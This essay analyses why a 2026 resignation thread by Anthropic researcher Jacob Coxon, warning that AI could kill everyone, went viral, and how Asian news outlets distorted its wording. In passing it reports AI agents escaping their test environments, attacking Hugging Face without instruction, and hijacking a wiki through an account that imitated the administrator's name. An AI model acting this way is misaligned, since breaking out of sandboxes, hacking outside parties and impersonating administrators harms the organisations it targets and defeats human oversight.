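Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI Doomlord" and suggested reading his most famous sentence by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin. The article is mostly about his sudden fame and the size of the reaction, which reached the singer Sheryl Crow. Its one argument is that Coxon revealed nothing new. That is largely true, but an old warning can still be correct, and Gizmodo doesn't claim that this one is wrong. Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" when the companies' chief executives said similar things in public.

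Karl Bode ridiculed the claim. Nick Heer (2026), in *A.I. Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out of Control*, approvingly quotes Bode's remark that there is no evidence of software gaining full human awareness and "soylent greening the entire eastern seaboard", a reference to a film in which people are turned into food. A week later Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blamed reporters for repeating the industry's "doomsday gibberish". But Coxon's thread doesn't predict that AI will become aware, and a system could be dangerous without awareness, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without it.

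Counterpoint's editors asked ChatGPT to satirise itself for the *“AI Armageddon” Edition* (2026). ChatGPT compared the companies' request for regulation to Dr Frankenstein running into the village to announce that his monster is alive and ask whether anyone knows how to kill it. The joke is aimed at the industry and is a short version of Newport's argument.

Others laughed at the panic or at the public's indifference to it. In *AI Doomsday Scold Dismayed That People Keep Making Plans* (Eckleburg, 2026), Yudkowsky warns that AI may kill everyone, and people go on making dinner reservations. Even someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% has little reason to cancel dinner, so the reservations need not mean that nobody believes him. *Pumpkin Spice and the AI Apocalypse* (Beege Welborn, 2026) set the warnings beside cosy autumn rituals.

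In the Daily Squib's *Message From AI* (2026), an AI replies that it is fairly safe but humans are not. Merchant makes the same point seriously, arguing that AI has done harm because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to. That is often true, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to.

The programmer Alex wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, partly blames the way researchers talk. Hubinger's exclamation mark made his comment about extinction sound cheerful. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, hedged too much. In a long post, he gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, for example by killing them. When wennerberg asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people who fear extinction and people who protest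 against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

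## How the thread reached more than 150 million views

People inside AI companies had warned about the technology before, but none had reached an audience close to the size of Coxon's. He posted the first of his seven messages at 5:04 pm Pacific time on Tuesday 8 September, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID number on X. Less than 20 hours later, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported 104 million views.

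| When | Views of the opening post | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 September, by 12:45 pm Pacific | 104 million | Hopkins |
| Wednesday 9 September | Over 110 million, then over 115 million | Axios |
| About Thursday 10 September | 140 million | Alberto |
| Thursday 10 September, 1:24 pm Pacific | Over 150 million | Fortune |
| Sunday 13 September, morning | 169 million | paddo |

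The post gained about 5 million views an hour at first, just under 2 million an hour over the next day, and a few hundred thousand an hour after that. More than 60% of the views it had by Sunday came in the first 20 hours, so later events, such as Amodei's essay on the 12th, can't have caused most of them.

All these figures are for the opening post, in which Coxon accuses two companies of "gambling with our lives" but doesn't mention extinction. His most famous sentence, that AI "could kill us all," is in a later post, which had 24.1 million views at one count, while Hubinger's reply to it had 40.2 million. Many people who saw the opening post probably never saw that sentence on X, though they may have read it in the news. The extinction claim may have reached more people on X through Hubinger than through Coxon, and The Information treated Hubinger's statement as the warning that went viral.

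### What a view is

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, so one person can account for several views. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) treated the views as more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg treated them as "over 100 million accounts". If the average account saw the post four times, 169 million views would have come from about 42 million accounts.

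An account can like a post only once, so likes are a better guide than views to how many people paid attention. paddo counted 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views. Neither number includes people who read about the thread in a newspaper or saw Coxon on television.

### Hinton, Leike and Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Lichtenberg dates Hinton's 10–20% estimate of catastrophe to the same time, but Axios gives no date for it. Hinton made his announcement through a newspaper, so it has no view count to compare with Coxon's.

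In May 2024, Jan Leike complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. His complaint drew 6.1 million views, but he didn't say in it that anyone would die.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril", mentioned bioweapons and the state of the world as well as AI, and said he planned to study poetry. The letter ended with a poem by William Stafford, and people online mocked it, according to the blog post *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*. The letter had about 1 million views after 48 hours. Its eventual total may have been much higher, but even 15 million would be less than a tenth of the views of Coxon's opening post.

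Coxon's warning was much more specific. He named two companies, said what could happen and by when, and attributed the belief to the people building the technology. paddo calls the earlier resignations the "same warning", but a stranger could understand Coxon's from one sentence, without the explanation Sharma's needed.

People who saw Sharma's letter reposted it about 5,000 times, or once per 200 views, while Coxon's opening post was reposted once per 1,030 views. The higher rate doesn't show that Sharma's letter was more persuasive, because repost rates usually fall as a post spreads beyond the people most interested in the subject. But it does suggest that the letter interested those who saw it, and that it failed mainly because it never got far beyond its first audience.

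### What had changed since February

Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says this year's incidents and breakthroughs had dried the ground by September. Most of those events came after Sharma's letter. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list the later ones in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. By March, Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. OpenAI's agents began escaping their test environments in May, but the public didn't learn how bad the escapes were until August.

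More AI news was still coming out in the week of Coxon's thread. Moody describes a disclosure, a few days before the thread, that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The agents made some of their edits from an account whose name looked like the administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the day Coxon resigned. People who read the February warning that the world was in peril had much less news to connect it to.

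The employees' July letter is a problem for this explanation. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, yet it drew much less attention. The incidents may have drawn wide attention only to a more frightening message than the letter's request for the means to slow down.

Public anger over data centres had also grown. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed one in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Lichtenberg cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

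In three separate trackers, opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Sharma posted during that shift, which would help explain why he got fewer views than Coxon. But by the same reasoning he should have got more than Leike, who resigned when hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres, and he got about a sixth as many.

### What politicians could safely say

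Lichtenberg also suggests that the "Overton window", the range of positions politicians can safely hold on an issue, had opened. Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at the Mackinac Center in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. The window moves as people get used to ideas that once sounded extreme. Ted Cruz could call the thread "scary as hell" in 2026, but a senator who said that about AI extinction ten years earlier might have looked ridiculous.

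This explains the political response better than it explains the view count. The opening post passed 100 million views in under 20 hours, while the politicians' responses came over about two days. Lambert wonders whether politicians helped spread the thread and links to a post by Bernie Sanders, but the post's ID number shows that Sanders posted it 15 hours after Coxon.

It had also become somewhat acceptable to talk publicly about AI causing human extinction before Sharma resigned. Representative Brad Sherman had held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

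Polls after the thread found similar or greater fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The headline figure in *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) is about 20 percentage points higher than YouGov's. But the gap doesn't measure a change of opinion, because it is easier to agree that AI "could threaten" survival than that it is likely to destroy humanity.

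This explanation also risks being circular. If the only evidence that the window has moved is that politicians are saying new things, then saying that the window has moved only describes the change and doesn't explain it.

### Colleagues and a newspaper

paddo thinks the thread spread because Anthropic's own staff confirmed it. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly said nothing. This time the head of alignment science agreed within an hour and a half and added a number. Axios says his support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

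The timing fits, because most of the views came after Hubinger's reply. The contrast with Leike is weaker than paddo suggests, since Altman publicly agreed with him that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". But admitting that a company has more work to do is very different from agreeing that its product could kill everyone.

paddo uses Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade" to describe how each endorsement made the next one easier, so the endorsements may have been partly a result of the attention and partly a cause of more.

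The Wall Street Journal's exclusive probably mattered most at the start. According to Alberto, Coxon had never posted on X before, so he can't have had much of an audience there. paddo reports that the Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sharma, by contrast, only posted a letter. But Hinton had The New York Times and a far bigger reputation, so a newspaper story doesn't guarantee a reaction like this one.

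### Cascades

The thread's early spread may also have helped it spread further. In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the "availability cascade", a chain reaction in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others, who do the same. The name comes from the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Kuran and Sunstein added that some people join in to avoid seeming indifferent to a danger that worries everyone else.

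One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Fear about it spread across the United States in the late 1970s and helped produce a major law on toxic waste, although scientists had trouble establishing how much harm the chemicals had done.

Small accidents can determine what becomes popular. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. They split some participants into separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Songs that were hits in one group often failed in another, though the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

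If warnings about AI work the same way, Coxon's might have drawn little attention had he posted it on a different evening, or Sharma's might have spread widely.

### What the comparison with Sharma can test

| Explanation | Does it predict that Sharma would reach far fewer people? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff backed the warning | Yes | Some may have spoken because it was already spreading |
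| A newspaper had an exclusive | Yes | Hinton had a major newspaper too |
| The message was plainer | Yes, in any month | A bestselling book had been just as blunt a year earlier |
| AI incidents and breakthroughs | Yes | The July letter came after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anger over data centres | Partly, because opinion was only just turning | Leike did better than Sharma with even less anger to draw on |
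| The Overton window | Only if it opened after February | Politicians mostly spoke after the first 100 million views |
| A cascade | No | It fits almost any result |

Staff endorsement and the year's incidents explain more of the thread's reach than the other causes do. They also strengthen each other, because "AI could kill all humans" is easier to believe when the head of alignment science says it after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies. The exclusive helped Coxon find his first readers, and a cascade probably multiplied the effects of the other causes.

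Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because there are only a few earlier warnings to compare and Coxon's differed from Sharma's in nearly every way. Separating the causes would require a warning from the same summer that was as blunt as Coxon's but that no colleague endorsed, or one like Sharma's that several colleagues endorsed.

### Reach and truth

Lichtenberg writes that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", but crowds are wise only when their members judge separately, because people who copy each other don't add information. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected nearly 800 separate guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair, and the middle guess was within 1% of the right answer.

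Economists have worked out how badly copying can go wrong. Suppose each person's own judgement of a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time. The first two people announce their answers, and they happen to agree. The third person should now copy them even if their own judgement points the other way, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. The chance that the first two were both wrong, given that they agreed, is

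0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31%.

A million people could therefore all give the wrong answer almost a third of the time, although a vote based on their separate judgements would almost certainly have been right.

A claim can also spread when it is entirely false. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a programmer confesses that he and other computer science students once walked into a crowded university computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. They had made it up. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the students couldn't stop the panic. Their listeners had some reason to believe them, since computer science students might be expected to know about viruses.

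The way the thread spread doesn't show that Coxon is wrong because, as Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is evidence that a warning is true only if true warnings tend to spread further than false ones. They may spread slightly further, because a real danger is more likely to produce alarming incidents and worried experts, and both help a warning spread. But a reader who has already considered the Hugging Face attack and Hubinger's post would be counting the same evidence twice if they also counted the thread's 169 million views.

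## How the press in Asia reported the warning

When Coxon posted his thread, it was 5:34 on Wednesday morning in India, 8:04 in China and 9:04 in South Korea, so journalists there had a full working day to cover it. By 9 am, the Free Press Journal in Mumbai had published Kanchwala (2026), *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, online. By that night, Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, had published two long articles.

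About two dozen articles from India, China, South Korea, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates are evidence of how the warning's wording changed before it reached readers. They can't show what Asia as a whole thought of the warning, especially as none of them is Japanese.

### Where the articles came from

Kanchwala and Mathrubhumi worked directly from the thread. Most other outlets relied on news agencies or American newspapers:

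- The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) appeared in India on 9 September under the paper's own byline. It shares a distinctive paraphrase with an article of the same day in Punjabi Jagran, which credits the Press Trust of India (PTI), so both probably used that agency's copy.
- The Korea Times printed a report by Agence France-Presse (AFP) on 10 September.
- The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), published in the United Arab Emirates the same day, is a Bloomberg story.
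- Chaiyaporn (2026), in *AI Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits Anthropic Over Human Safety Risks*, wrote in English for Thailand's Chiang Rai Times on 11 September.
- Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), from 17 September, appears to be a Wall Street Journal profile. Hong (2026) retold the profile in Korean the next day for the news site Insight.

None of these outlets seems to have interviewed Coxon. An Indian or Korean reader who saw the story in several papers may have been reading the work of the same few reporters each time.

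The most careful Indian article was Open Magazine's staff explainer, *‘AI could kill us all’*. It said that nobody could independently verify Coxon's claims about executives' private fears, and that Hubinger's 10% was his own estimate. It also said that one resignation probably wouldn't slow the industry down.

### The headlines side by side

Yin (2026) based an article on the thread and the Journal's first interview, and Huxiu republished it from the Chinese app WeChat. Herald Economy's US edition (2026), published for Korean readers in America, combined Coxon's warning with Amodei's call to slow down. The table compares these two headlines and four others with Coxon's sentence.

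| Source | Wording, in English | Builders' belief kept? | "Could" kept? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread, 8 September | AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Yes | Yes | End of the decade |
| Kanchwala, 9 September | "It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade" | No | Yes | End of the decade |
| Yin, 9 September | Fear of AGI out of control: may cause human extinction within ten years | No | Yes | Ten years |
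| Punjabi Jagran, 9 September | AI could become death for humans within a decade | No | Yes | Ten years |
| The National, 10 September | "AI could kill us all" | No | Yes | None |
| Herald Economy, 13 September | "AI, humanity wiped out within ten years" | No | No | Ten years |
| Hong, 18 September | "AI will kill humanity within ten years" | No | No | Ten years |

All six headlines left out Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. He shares their fear, so the omission doesn't misrepresent him badly, but it makes the warning easier to dismiss as one young man's prediction.

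Hong's headline uses the Korean *jugil geot* ("will kill"), although the warning was that AI "could" kill. The article has *jugil sudo itda* ("might kill") and correctly attributes the belief to the people developing AI. Herald Economy's headline has no verb, and the line beneath it calls extinction only "possible". Readers of both had to go past the headline to learn that nobody was predicting extinction with certainty.

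The wrong deadline was more common. In English, "the decade" can mean the 2020s, while "a decade" is any ten years. The Korean phrase in both headlines, *10-nyeon*, means ten years, and a translator who means the 2020s has to use a different expression. Hubinger's estimate, which did cover ten years, was also in the news that week, so the two would have been easy to confuse. The mistake puts the deadline about six years too late. Yin and Punjabi Jagran give the right deadline in their articles, but Hong repeats the wrong one when translating Coxon's sentence, so a Korean reader couldn't learn the right one by reading on. The headline on Hong's article therefore makes the danger sound more certain but less urgent than Coxon did.

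Punjabi Jagran's headline used the Punjabi word *kal*, which can mean death or famine. The English version in the page's title mistakenly uses the second meaning, so it reads that AI "could become a famine for humans".

### Changes inside the articles

Some papers softened the warning. The Pioneer wrote that many people in the AI sector believe the technology could cause "catastrophic harm" by the end of the decade, and Punjabi Jagran published a very similar sentence about great harm. A cyberattack that killed 10,000 people would be catastrophic harm, but far less severe than the death of everyone. The Pioneer also slightly misquoted Coxon as writing that no other human activity poses "a comparable level of danger", when he had written "this level of danger".

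The Korea Times ran AFP's correct report on the same page as a summary and a list of key facts that misstate it. The report quotes Coxon on what the builders believe and says that Hubinger "estimated" the risk at more than 10%. The summary above the report presents the belief as Coxon's own, and the list attributes the 10% to Anthropic. Someone who read only the top of the page would have thought that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, had officially put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%.

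Even Open Magazine's explainer made two errors. Coxon wrote that progress "is not slowing", but the explainer reports him as saying it is "not slowing quickly enough", which implies that it is slowing. It also says a halt might be necessary "in extreme circumstances", a condition he never set.

A Chinese translation of the warning was among the most accurate. Phoenix's *Anthropic researcher's resignation floods the internet* (2026), written by the technology outlet ifanr on 10 September, preserves Coxon's claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It also lists warnings that seven AI insiders made within four days and links to the original posts. The article opens with a Silicon Valley joke that people leaving ordinary technology jobs talk about their next adventure, while people leaving AI say they have stared into the abyss and are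 retiring to write poetry.

### From what builders believe to what humans can control

Several writers moved the emphasis from extinction to control. Kanchwala's headline puts "Out of Control" in quotation marks, but the phrase comes from Coxon's Journal interview, not the thread. Yin opens by saying Anthropic and its competitors are racing to build systems they can't control. Coxon clearly fears this, but the thread only implies it. Yin also garbles Coxon's forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, writing instead that the most aggressive scenarios may be out of control.

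On 6 October, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported, citing Bloomberg and others, that a former Anthropic researcher had warned that humanity might be unable to control AI. The headline reflected new testimony that Coxon had given to New York City Council the day before, so it isn't the bigger distortion it appears to be. He told the hearing that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. He thought people were more likely than not to lose control if the race continued, with extinction as the worst case. He called the industry's approach extremely reckless and said companies shouldn't release powerful AI first and fix its problems later, as they do with ordinary software.

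The phrase "any AI system" goes further than Coxon's statement in September that current AI was not yet a threat to civilisation. The two statements are compatible if he meant that nobody can reliably make a model behave, since a chatbot can disobey its developer without endangering anyone. The council was considering an AI "kill switch", which would immediately shut down a system that gets out of control or behaves dangerously. Coxon said it could help in the short term but wouldn't guarantee safety in the long term.

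This hearing may be one reason some later accounts date the warning to October. iNews24 distinguished the hearing from the warning, noting that Coxon had left Anthropic the previous month. Mathrubhumi, Open Magazine and The Korea Times correctly described his work as pretraining. The National's picture caption called the thread a "missive", which is slightly closer to "open letter", the term other accounts used.

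On 10 September, Kanchwala (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, an article based on Axios' interview. According to Hong, Coxon rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers were already saying in private. Coxon said he is certainly a "doomer" if the word means somebody who thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing.

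### Lee Sedol and the safety job

Hong's article describes parts of Coxon's life that bear on his motives. He represented Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and 2017, winning silver and then bronze. In 2016 he watched Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and realised that machines might match human intuition and creativity. Hong calls the effect of that match, known in Korea as the "AlphaGo shock", the turning point of Coxon's life.

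After Cambridge, Coxon joined a group of rationalists in London and worked briefly in commodities trading. At OpenAI, a friend convinced him that pretraining could endanger the world, but he kept working on it. He became seriously interested in safety only when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and he joined the company in May. Two months later he read about AI models hacking outside organisations, which he described as an "oh my God" moment.

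This gives Ben Goertzel some support, because Coxon knew the rationalists before he worked on AI. But someone sent into a lab to change it probably wouldn't have waited three years to take a serious interest in safety. Friends were surprised that he left on ethical grounds. He said he hadn't coordinated the posts with anyone at Anthropic, though that denial doesn't cover campaigners outside the company.

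Coxon discussed his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but decided against it because even safety work at Anthropic felt like taking part in the race. Joe Benton, the Anthropic safety researcher who had called his account "broadly accurate", soon left as well. Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* (2026) covered Benton's departure on 12 September. Benton urged the public to demand more transparency from AI companies, which Coxon had not done in his thread.

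### What Korean commentators discussed

Korean opinion writers were at least as interested in Amodei as in Coxon. The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026), an editorial of 16 September, begins with Amodei's call to slow down and says that AI has reached "an awkward stage". An opinion article in the Electronic Times on 27 September, about whether pacing AI is necessary and feasible, credits Amodei's essay with starting the debate, leaving out both Coxon and the July letter by lab employees. This is understandable for a business readership, since Amodei runs a company that could slow down, while Coxon no longer worked at one.

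*The Anthropic CEO's "warning"* (Park, 2026), a column published in the Segye Ilbo newspaper on 13 September, approaches the subject through what AI has already done. Park recalls that Anthropic was the main topic at a San Francisco conference in April, where people expected its Claude Cowork tool to replace much of the work of software companies. Claude had also performed well in the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran. Readers who worry about their jobs or about military AI can find these examples alarming even if they don't believe in superintelligence.

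Lee Kwang-jae, who chairs the budget committee of South Korea's National Assembly, made the clearest attempt to connect Coxon with national policy. ZDNet Korea published his column, Lee (2026), *The questions posed by Masayoshi Son and Anthropic's Jacob Coxon*, on 15 September. The column is addressed to Korean society and discusses Coxon's resignation alongside a speech in Tokyo by Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Son predicted that by 2040 AI would produce a fifth of the world economy, worth 7,000 trillion yen a year.

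Son and Coxon both expect AI to become vastly more capable. South Korea has to prepare for that without much say in how it happens, because its parliament can fund research or help people who lose their jobs but can't stop a training run in San Francisco.

The criticism that the labs benefit from their own warnings also reached Korea. In a HuffPost Korea headline on 28 September, Yoo (2026) asked whether the caution of OpenAI and Anthropic was really corporate self-interest, and complained that present dangers go unaddressed in the meantime. The article relies on an American source, an Associated Press analysis which found that companies warning about AI were leading the discussion of how to regulate it. The criticism has extra force in Korea, which hosts neither company, because rules that the two help to write in Washington could shape the AI that Koreans use.

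### China's place in the race

Coxon never names China in his thread, but it is the obvious other side of the "global race" he wants to prevent. Yin mentions rising Chinese competitors as one of the pressures that make compromises on safety almost inevitable, but concentrates on the American companies. Yin also expands on Coxon's comparison with the Manhattan Project, adding that AI lacks even a decent international regulatory framework.

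Later the same day, Huxiu's *Researcher warns the AI race is "betting the lives of all humanity"* (2026) explained the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down first. Its example was Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, under which the company will delay development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant, so it no longer has to wait if it believes a rival has caught up.

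The article changes Coxon's proposal. It says he called on leading American labs to agree on a pace and, if necessary, to stop improving their models for a while. Coxon had suggested a ban to prevent a worldwide race, but a Chinese reader of this version could easily conclude that the ban concerned only Americans.

Coxon said more about China a week later. Phoenix's *Ex-researcher criticises Anthropic for provoking the race* (2026) translates a Business Insider report on a question-and-answer session he held on X on 15 September. He said Anthropic's leaders were too wary of both the Chinese and American governments to believe negotiations could succeed. He also accused the company of largely starting the latest race towards self-improving AI because it thought the race was inevitable. As evidence, he said OpenAI had to drop projects such as its video generator, Sora, because Anthropic was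 pushing so hard.

If he is right, Anthropic helped cause the race that it uses to justify its own speed. The Sora example is suggestive, but OpenAI could also have dropped an expensive product to save money. Phoenix reports Amodei's reply, from a CNN interview, that the wrong people would end up controlling AI if Anthropic developed it too slowly.

Phoenix's headline is about the rivalry between the two American companies, and the article quotes nobody from China on whether talks could work. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, had given one Chinese view two days before Coxon's session. He distrusted Anthropic, much as Anthropic's leaders distrust China, according to Coxon. Liu's blog and articles on Huxiu or Phoenix are not statements of Chinese policy, but the hotline the two governments agreed on that autumn shows that some negotiation was possible.
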